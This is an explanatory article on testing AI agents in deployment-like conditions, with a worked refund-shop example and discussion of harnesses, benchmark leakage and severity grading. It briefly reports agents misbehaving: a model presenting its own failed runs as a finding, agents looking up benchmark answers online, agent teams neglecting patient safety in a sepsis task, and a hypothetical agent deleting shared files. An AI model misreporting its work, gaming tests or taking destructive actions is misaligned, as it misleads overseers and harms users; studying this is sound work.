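# Contextual evaluation of AI agents: testing whole systems under deployment conditions

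## What an AI agent is and how its evaluation differs from a model's

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code, fill in web forms and move data between programs. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines such a system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. This software, which engineers also call the harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and runs the loop in which the model acts.

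Under the traditional textbook definition, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. It describes a system as more of an agent when its surroundings are complex, people supervise it less, and the model's output decides the next step.

Researchers have mostly used model-centric benchmarks to compare language models. These are fixed sets of tasks with a standard setup and automatic scoring. Contextual evaluation instead tests the whole agent, model and harness together, in conditions that match a particular deployment.

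### One refund request, step by step

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to handle its 2,000 monthly refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery, and a staff member must approve any refund above $100.

1. Instruction: the harness puts together a text for the model, which contains the shop's standing rules, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
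2. Model output: the model generates more text. Some of it may be reasoning. The rest is a request, in a fixed format, to look up this customer's orders.
3. Tool call: the model has no access to the database of its own, so the harness reads the request, checks its format and runs the look-up.
4. Tool result: the database returns two kettles, one for $64 that arrived nine days ago and one for $89 that arrived four months ago. The harness adds this to the text.
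5. Memory write: the model asks to save a note with the order number, the fault and the delivery date. The harness stores the note outside the conversation, where a later step can find it, or a new conversation next week.
6. Next step: the harness sends the longer text back to the model, which now requests a $64 refund. The payment system returns a confirmation, and the model drafts a message to the customer.
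7. Stop: the model produces a closing message with no tool request in it, and the harness ends the loop. A limit on the number of steps would also have ended it.

A run is one such attempt, from the instruction until the agent stops. The trace records the run's messages, tool calls, tool results and timings. The end state is the condition of files, databases and accounts when the run is over; here, the customer has the $64 back and the ticket is closed. The trace and the end state may not match. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says in its last message that a flight is booked. The evaluator has to check whether the reservation is in the database.

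Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene*, write the loop down formally. Let $g$ be the task, $o_0$ the first thing the agent receives, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the reasoning, the action and the result at step $i$. After $t$ steps the trace is

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_i, a_i, o_i)_{i=1}^{t})$$

and the next action is a random draw from a distribution $\pi$ that depends on the task and on the trace so far:

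$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

Because the action is a draw, two runs of the same request can come out differently. And because the trace sits behind the bar, the result of each step can influence every choice after it. (Many harnesses shorten or summarise a long trace before the model receives it, which adds another place for errors to enter.)

### What an early mistake does to the rest of a run

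Suppose that at step 5 the model picks the older kettle, so the note in memory gives a delivery date four months ago. The model compares that date with the 30-day rule and writes a refusal to a customer who is owed $64. The refusal is correct reasoning given the text the model received. Errors don't carry over this way in a list of exam questions, where a wrong answer to question three doesn't change question four.

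If each step of an agent's task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error, then all $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, the probability of completing every step is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula and shows that real models depart from it.

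Their experiment gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before they answer were largely unaffected, so this mechanism probably matters less for agents that run on such models.

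Agents also repair errors, which has the opposite effect. Duan and colleagues examined 1,259 traces of agents working in browsers and office programs and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 without help. They corrected about 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. In 172 cases the agent recovered without visibly noticing the error. A repair here means only that the agent resolved the local error, and the whole task could still fail.

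Some errors persist in an agent's environment whatever its history contains. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). They froze an agent just after it had written to a database, then separately varied whether the tool result reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. A model continued from that point. When the change was missing, the model finished 28% of tasks after a false report of success and 45% after a truthful report of failure. When the change was present, it finished 49% after a truthful report of success and 38% after a false report of failure.

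Pakhomov and colleagues created those mismatches on purpose, but mismatches also arise without intervention. On a second benchmark, where agents fill a grid with values, they declared themselves done in 1,074 episodes. In 393 of these, the grid held a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as set. Pakhomov and colleagues caution that their experiments do not estimate how often this happens in use. Still, it is hard to see how a test of the model's text alone could find such errors, for example a refund to the wrong order with a valid confirmation from the payment system.

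### What changes in the test

A tester could score a model on the shop's policy with a fixed question, such as whether a customer gets a refund for an item that arrived damaged nine days ago if the limit is 30 days. A program compares the model's answer with a key, and every other model gets the same question. A model might answer correctly every time while the agent that uses it still fails, because the look-up returned two kettles or the harness cut off the end of the policy.

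The tester runs the agent in a test environment, which consists of the accounts, data, software and simulated or real people that the agent acts on. For the shop, this might be a copy of the order database, a dummy payment system and a second model that plays the customer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes three stages. First, the tester wipes the environment and fills it with fresh data so that nothing carries over from an earlier run. Then the harness runs the loop and records the trace. Finally, the tester checks for side effects. For example, to find out whether the agent sent an email, the tester reads the dummy mail server's log instead of asking the model.

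A grader decides whether a run succeeded, and it can be a program, a person or another model. Anthropic sketches graders for a refund task much like the shop's. Programs check that the ticket is closed, the refund went through, the agent verified the customer's identity and the amount was at most $100. A model judges whether the agent explained the decision clearly.

The result applies to the model and the harness together, as Anthropic also points out. If the shop changes the harness, by adding a tool or shortening the instructions, it has a different agent, and the old result may no longer hold.

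### The case for contextual evaluation

The term comes from the World Economic Forum, an international organisation that brings companies and governments together. In December 2025 Larsen, in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, argued that traditional evaluation relies on model-centric benchmarks, while agents consist of models plus tools, memory, feedback loops and user interactions, all in changing environments. Assurance therefore has to come from tests in environments "that mirror actual deployment conditions". Larsen names several dimensions such tests should cover. For the refund agent they would come to roughly this:

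- Task success: the share of requests that end with the right amount going to the right customer, or with a justified refusal.
- Tool-use reliability: whether calls to the order database and the payment system are valid, concern the right order and happen only once.
- Behaviour over time: whether the agent still applies the policy six months on, after a model update or a change in the shop's rules.
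- User trust and interaction: whether customers understand the answer and accept it, or ask for a human.
- Operational robustness: what the agent does when the payment system times out or a customer sends a photo and no order number.

Larsen's list also includes "performance", which would cover completion time and throughput, two of the metrics in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025). That white paper, written with the consultancy Capgemini, presents the same position at greater length. It argues that agent benchmarks usually have predefined tasks, static environments and a single right outcome, and that they rarely capture unclear success criteria or changing workflows.

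The Forum bases this argument on how agents work and doesn't measure how far benchmark results differ from performance in deployment. The experiments on early mistakes support the premise that the surroundings matter, but they don't show how closely a test environment has to resemble the real one. No test fully meets a requirement to "mirror" it. The Forum also concedes in the white paper that although deployment gives the most accurate evidence, adopters (the organisations that deploy agents) often lack the resources to design thorough tests.

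### From question sets to agent benchmarks

Early language-model benchmarks were collections of questions. El Filali and Bedar trace their development from GLUE and SuperGLUE, which tested language understanding, to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on professional and academic subjects that leading models have effectively solved. Programming tests had a similar form. A typical problem in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, was self-contained and needed only a few lines of code.

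*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2023) tested 27 models in eight interactive environments, including a computer terminal, a database, a card game and a shopping site. Tasks took an estimated 5 to 50 turns. The researchers also recorded whether each run ended because the model finished, exceeded its context limit, broke the required format, chose an impossible action or ran out of turns. They judged that even GPT-4, the strongest model tested, was not yet usable as a practical agent. They deliberately kept the harness simple and used the same approach for every model, so AgentBench used agent tasks but still served to compare models.

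In *SWE-bench* (October 2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. They graded each solution by running the project's tests, both those that had failed before the fix and a median of 51 others that check that existing features still work. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In that first experiment, a search program picked out some files and the model wrote its change in one go, so the models weren't acting as agents. Harnesses that let a model explore the code from a command line came later.

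Scores on web tasks were also low. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the best GPT-4 agent scored 10.59% on WebArena, a set of working copies of common kinds of website, and describes the evaluation of agents as "in its infancy".

Coding scores have since risen very fast. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the original, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were faulty.

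Newer benchmarks have moved closer to everyday use. GAIA2, which Meta and Hugging Face released in 2025, places the agent in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, contacts and files. El Filali and Bedar write that some of its tools fail by design and some instructions conflict, so the agent has to ask for clarification. In τ-bench, a model plays the customer in retail support and airline booking, which is close to the refund agent's job. Both benchmarks still use the same settings for everyone who runs them.

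Tests outside simulated settings began early but on a small scale. The 2023 survey describes a project at the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, that tested four agents on 12 real-world tasks, from finding a text to fine-tuning a language model. The World Economic Forum's white paper now recommends that companies make testing in a real setting a regular stage. They would first test agents in a sandbox that mirrors the company's own tasks, then allow limited live use under close monitoring before deploying them fully. Larsen therefore says that AgentBench and SWE-bench provide "early signals".

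### Which question each kind of test answers

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish two groups who use evaluation results, and they think people underrate the difference. Model developers and researchers want to know which changes to the training data or design make a model more accurate, while companies that build products want to know which system to use. The two groups have reason to treat cost differently. Researchers can justify leaving prices out, because prices fall over time and a benchmark should give the same result next year, but a company choosing a system pays today's price. On HumanEval, Kapoor and colleagues found agents with similar accuracy whose costs differed by almost a factor of 100. If the refund agent's two candidate designs cost 5 cents and $5 per request (invented prices again), the monthly bill for 2,000 requests is $100 or $10,000.

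Most adopters will need both kinds of test, at different stages. The shop cannot build a copy of its systems and run hundreds of requests through every model on the market, so it can reasonably use published benchmarks to narrow the list to three or four. Those benchmarks don't cover its two-kettle customers or its payment system, and the decision to let an agent issue refunds depends on both. Contextual tests cover them, but the results are of little use to other shops. Some people may need only one kind of test. A researcher comparing two training methods has no deployment to match, and an adopter that buys a finished agent may have little use for a ranking of models because it cannot choose the one inside.

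## What a published benchmark score can and cannot tell an adopter

A published score describes one setup. Behind a line such as "85% on a customer-service benchmark" (an invented figure) stand a version of a model, a harness, a budget and a method of grading, and a change in any of these can move the number by more than the gap between rival models. Before the shop uses such scores to pick candidates for its refund agent, it should find out six things:

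- Model: the exact version, and which company's servers ran it.
- Harness: which one, and whether the model developer, the benchmark's operator or someone else built it.
- Tools: what the agent could use, for example web search or a program that runs code.
- Token budget: how much text the model could read and write, counted in tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), and at what reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model reasons before it acts.
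- Runs: how many attempts each task got, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
- Grader: who or what judged the runs, and what counted as success.

Some publishers supply most of this. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives OpenAI's model 67 points on an index of coding agents when run in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. Claude Fable 5 scores about the same in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The report also lists costs next to the scores. GPT-6 Astra's price per token was 2.5 times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but at maximum effort it used about a third of the tokens, so the coding tasks cost about the same. An adopter who compared only price lists would have expected them to cost more. On the firm's broader index, the token savings didn't make up for the higher price.

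### One model at 62.7% and at 99.9%

The clearest case of a harness changing a score is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores and costs for the same model in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for each whole test, to the nearest thousand dollars.

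| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

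The standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long for the context window. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

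OpenAI had described the mechanism in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in explaining away a low score, and it concludes by advising readers to use its own interface. But ARC Prize, which has no such interest, later found the same pattern in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

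The difference then got lost in the reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, put the 99.9% in its opening lines, and TNW found that many outlets, itself included, had set that figure against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. In the standard harness the newer model scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but a much smaller one than readers were given. (The 99.9% is also the best of six settings, though the other five are close.)

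Newer models haven't closed the gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%. A buyer who compared each company's best published score could easily rank these models in the wrong order for either setup.

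ARC Prize now publishes both results, the standard harness score for comparing models on equal terms and the adapter score for measuring how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. If the shop plans to build on a provider's own interface, the adapter score is probably the closer guide, though the shop's harness will still differ from both setups.

A trend over time can also mix the effects of the model and the harness. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% of projects at the index's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newer models also ran in stronger harnesses, so an adopter can't tell from these figures how much of the rise it would get by changing only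 the model.

### What moved the results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

ARC-AGI-3 is a single benchmark of puzzle games, and memory between moves may matter more there than in most office work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider comparison of 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The researchers' software started each agent in its own isolated environment, ran hundreds of these in parallel, recorded every model call and added up the tokens and the cost. Earlier evaluators had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

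The harness mattered here too, though less. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so a test in just one of these harnesses would have favoured one company's models. Testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, while testing Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times as much, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Both the model and the harness changed between these tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

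Kapoor and colleagues also compared harnesses built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one of their own. The specialised harnesses won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general one was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The shop may therefore be unable to match a score from a benchmark-tuned harness with a plain refund agent, but if it tunes a harness to refunds, that harness may do better than a general one did in public tests.

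In the most quoted result, Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. In the abstract, they describe higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is stronger than the result because the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference and chance decided every pair, a count of 21 or more would occur about one time in five, and more often with ties included. The result is therefore only weak evidence that more effort does harm, though it is good evidence against assuming that it always helps.

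The counts also don't show why accuracy fell in some cases. It may have been chance, since most combinations ran only once. Another possible reason is that the extra reasoning was modest. "High" meant 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean, so the same label can stand for different amounts of computation. Longer reasoning might also make a model more cautious in a test that rewards guessing. Kapoor and colleagues found something close to this on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, where Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes held back a correct answer because it had been instructed not to guess, but they didn't link this to the effort setting. By contrast, going from medium to maximum effort in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness added 24 points. It helps to note the effort level with the score and to try more than one level on one's own tasks.

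Paying more for a model did not guarantee a better result. On each of nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues identified the agents that no other agent beat on accuracy at the same or lower cost. The most expensive agent tested was in that group on only one benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the small model o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

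### Model versions, single runs and leaked answers

Two tests that report the same model name may not have used exactly the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the new version was released. OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, could by default answer one call with a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next with the same model at 8-bit precision.

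Then there is the number of runs. Some of the leaderboard's benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, which is why Kapoor and colleagues mostly made do with one run per task and no estimate of uncertainty. A reader can make a rough estimate. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of their kind, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

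For a score of 50% on 50 tasks this is 7 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 36% to 64%. With 500 tasks it narrows to about 46% to 54%. A lead of five points on a 50-task benchmark is thus poor grounds for choosing a supplier. (Two agents that attempt the same tasks can be compared somewhat more precisely than this, if the publisher releases the results task by task.)

A score also depends on who or what graded the work. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, for expert human graders, but many published results come from GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model grades the work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of how the same tasks can become a different kind of test. Graders can also be faulty, and a project's maintainers would not always accept a patch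 that passes automatic tests.

Finally, an agent may have had access to the answers. Test questions often end up in a model's training data, word for word or as close paraphrases. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues counted eight cases in which an agent found the official answer online, in the published dataset or in a research paper. They also found that the example conversations supplied with the official harness for τ-bench's airline tasks included actual tasks from the benchmark, and they had to discard those results after paying for the runs. They noticed only because they read the logs, since the score alone would not have shown the problem. Refund requests from the shop's own files are much less likely to have leaked, as long as the shop keeps them private.

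### Why a score can be wrong in either direction

Leakage inflates benchmark scores, but Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. If so, an adopter cannot correct for these errors just by subtracting a safety margin from the score.

Their argument that benchmark scores overstate performance starts from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Training and benchmarks both need tasks with a precise description and an automatic grader, so a task that works for testing also works for training. Some software, such as the platform Harbor, serves both purposes. Even if developers keep the test tasks secret, they can train on tasks that closely resemble them, and the score may then improve by more than the model's performance on messier work.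 The incentive to raise scores can also make a model less useful. For example, a model that always guesses will get more multiple-choice medical questions right, but it will be worse at supporting a doctor who needs to know when the model is unsure.

This argument identifies a risk without measuring it. Practice on clearly defined tasks can also build skills that carry over to other work, and the argument gives no way to tell how much of a particular score reflects those skills. The risk should be largest for benchmarks that developers watch closely and for jobs that least resemble those benchmarks.

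A benchmark score can also understate an agent's ability for more mundane reasons. An agent that could have done the task may get stuck on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), reach a provider's limit on requests or be unable to operate a badly made button. In the leaderboard's runs on three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one such barrier, for example a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed attempts. Some of these barriers didn't cause the failure, so 40% is best read as an upper limit on the share of failures they explain. Scores can also be low because a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can't spend much on each. One experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, more than such a benchmark could spend on every task.

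Whether such a failure counts as an error in the benchmark depends on what the score is used for. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues mainly want to know the most that agents can do under favourable conditions, as early warning for governments and companies, and for that purpose a CAPTCHA is noise. The shop wants to know what usually happens. If the courier's website shows its refund agent a CAPTCHA whenever it checks a delivery, the CAPTCHA is part of the job. If only the benchmark's websites have CAPTCHAs, the public score is too low for the shop's purposes. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't turn a benchmark score into a forecast, because the size and even the direction of the correction depend on the deployment.

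### A tie on the index and 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared benchmark results with performance on its own work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI has also built a test from tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders check each output against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work. An output that meets all of them is good enough to use without human involvement.

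In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. Only a knowledgeable reader would catch an error like that, and it could spoil an otherwise competent report.

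A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of both leaders. These two roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, and neither met the standard for an employee.

A combined index can hide this sort of difference because strength in one field offsets weakness in another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the index down for the earlier pair and found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on software engineering. Other publishers' rankings also depend on the mix of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from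 fields such as chip design, finance and law, but still judged it bad at software engineering.

Epoch's test is also limited because it covers only one research organisation's work, which staff grade by standards that other employers may not share. For an online shop, the 17-point gap suggests that two models with nearly the same index score may perform quite differently on its refunds, but it is no reason to prefer Claude. The shop would have to test both models on its own refunds to find out how they compare.

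### One agent's score and a team's behaviour

Most public scores describe a single agent, while adopters increasingly divide a job among several. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves safely alone also does so in a team. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them while discharging the other 73 patients would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

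The researchers compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, with about 30 runs of each. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, while teams running on the other four models lost 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how its team would perform on another.

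Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer stuck to its assigned part, and teams tried out the complete program less often than single agents did. Teams were also less likely to notice the harm, or to fix it once they had noticed. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. For the recommender, the explanation held up consistently for only one model. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change any part, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

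All five models were Anthropic's, and the tasks forced a trade-off that many jobs don't involve, so the size of these gaps may not carry over. The same problem could still arise at the shop, though. Suppose the shop gives one agent the customer's photo, a second the refund policy and a third the payment system. Each may do its part as instructed while none of them checks that the kettle in the photo is the one in the order. Neither a published score for the model in any of the three roles nor the shop's own separate test of each agent would cover that check.

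### Where benchmarks earn their place

Benchmarks are still useful to an adopter, and most of the alternatives are worse at what benchmarks do well. They're cheap, and someone else has usually already paid to run them. On the leaderboard, testing a model on ScienceAgentBench cost $13 on average, and even Online Mind2Web averaged a little over $450, which would not buy much of an expert's time for grading by hand. Benchmarks also give every model the same tasks, and other people can repeat them, which is how ARC Prize could check OpenAI's complaint about the harness. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues want more evaluation on long, messy real-world tasks, but they propose such studies as a complement to benchmarks and concede that they can't cleanly rank models. With only a few attempts, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

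Epoch's October results also contain some evidence that benchmarks produce a sensible shortlist. The two models at the top of its index, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also led on Epoch's own work. This is a single case with six models, but it fits the rest of the evidence that large benchmark differences usually reflect real differences in performance, while small ones between leading models often don't.

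### What the shop may conclude from a score

A benchmark score shows only what share of a specific set of tasks a grader judged a model to have completed, on a certain date and with a particular harness and budget. If a vendor can't supply these details, the shop should treat the score as advertising.

Once the blanks are filled in, the shop can drop models that fall far behind the rest on several relevant benchmarks run in comparable harnesses. It should keep those within a few points of each other and use price and speed to choose which to try first. It should give more weight to a customer-service benchmark with a simulated payment system than to a general index. The shop should recheck a low score before dropping a model, because the harness may have discarded the model's memory, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

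The shop can't use the score to forecast its own results. The invented 85% success rate on airline bookings doesn't mean that the agent will handle 1,700 of the shop's 2,000 monthly refund requests correctly, or that it will fail harmlessly on the other 300. Most benchmarks score a refusal to act and a payment to the wrong customer both as zero, but the wrong payment is far more expensive for the shop.

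## Describing the job and setting the standard the agent must meet

Before anyone tests the refund agent, the shop has to write down what the job is and how well the agent must do it. Otherwise testers will disagree about whether a run failed. Suppose the agent refunds a broken kettle 31 days after delivery because the customer was in hospital. A tester following the written policy would count this as an error, while a manager who has always made such exceptions would call it good service. The description should cover the task and its limits, the users, the systems the agent interacts with, the actions it may take, who reviews its output and what the agent replaces.

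### The refund agent's profile

Larsen proposes seven dimensions for an agent's profile, which the World Economic Forum defines more fully in its white paper. For the refund agent, with invented details, the profile might look like this:

| Dimension | Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What task does it perform? | Decides refund requests, pays those that qualify and tells the customer. Exchanges, warranty claims and suspected fraud go to staff. |
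| Role | Is it a specialist or a generalist? | Specialist: refunds for this shop only. |
| Predictability | Does the same input give the same output? | No. Two runs of one request can end differently. |
| Autonomy | How much does it plan and decide alone? | Medium: it chooses its look-ups and when to question the customer, but not the policy. |
| Authority | What may it access and do? | Reads orders and deliveries and pays up to $100. Larger refunds need staff approval. |
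| Use case | In what domain and workflow does it work? | Customer service by email and chat, 2,000 requests a month from the shop's customers. |
| Environment | How simple or complex are the conditions? | Fairly complex: customers leave out facts or lie, photos are blurred and the payment system sometimes times out. |

Ratings such as "medium" are the weakest part of the profile. The Forum rates a robot vacuum cleaner as medium in autonomy and low in authority, but it offers no scale that would lead two people to the same rating. The concrete entries are more useful to a tester, who can turn "Pays up to $100" directly into a test case where the shop owes a customer $101.

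Larsen treats autonomy and authority as design choices, so the shop can change those two rows if the agent does badly in testing. It could let the agent only draft refunds and have staff pay them. In a playbook from May 2026, the World Economic Forum recommends sorting an agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited ones. Looking up an order would be permitted, a $150 refund would be conditional, and showing one customer another's address would be prohibited. The Forum also recommends that the adopter record whether actions with serious consequences can be reversed, who approves them and where problems are escalated.

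The seven dimensions leave out who reviews the work and what the agent replaces, so the shop adds both. Staff review refunds above $100, and the agent replaces employees who handle requests by hand at $6 each (again invented).

### Severe failures need a limit of their own

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical file-management agents, both 80% accurate. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

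GPT-5's failures on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks also varied widely in severity. In *GDPval* (2025), a second group of experts rated work that had lost to a human's version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% in the catastrophic class, which included insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In 23% of ratings, the second expert thought the model's version was the better one. Since even experts disagree this often, the shop should attach examples to each class before anyone starts grading:

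- Minor: the right decision with a confusing explanation.
- Serious: a wrong refusal, a wrong amount or a second payment for the same kettle.
- Severe: a customer's personal data sent to a stranger, or a trick that lets a fraudster collect refund after refund.

It is tempting to give each class a weight and add everything up. Rabanser and colleagues do this with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for violations of low, medium and high severity. Their safety score is

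$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation})$$

where the second factor is the average weight among tasks with a violation. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, since an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead. But the safety score is an average too. An agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a high-severity violation in 1%. The shop should therefore count severe failures separately and refuse to release the agent if a single one occurs in testing.

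Even that rule can miss rare failures. If the agent leaks personal data once in 10,000 requests, the shop can expect a leak about every five months, but a test of 200 requests has only a 2% chance of showing one. The shop therefore also needs a safeguard in the software, such as a look-up tool that returns only the verified customer's own orders. The Forum's playbook calls for controls that the system enforces, with stricter limits on irreversible actions.

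### When review pays for itself

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, an agent that gets 10% of tasks wrong will pass errors to customers on 2% of tasks. Without review, the agent would need an error rate of 2% to do as well.

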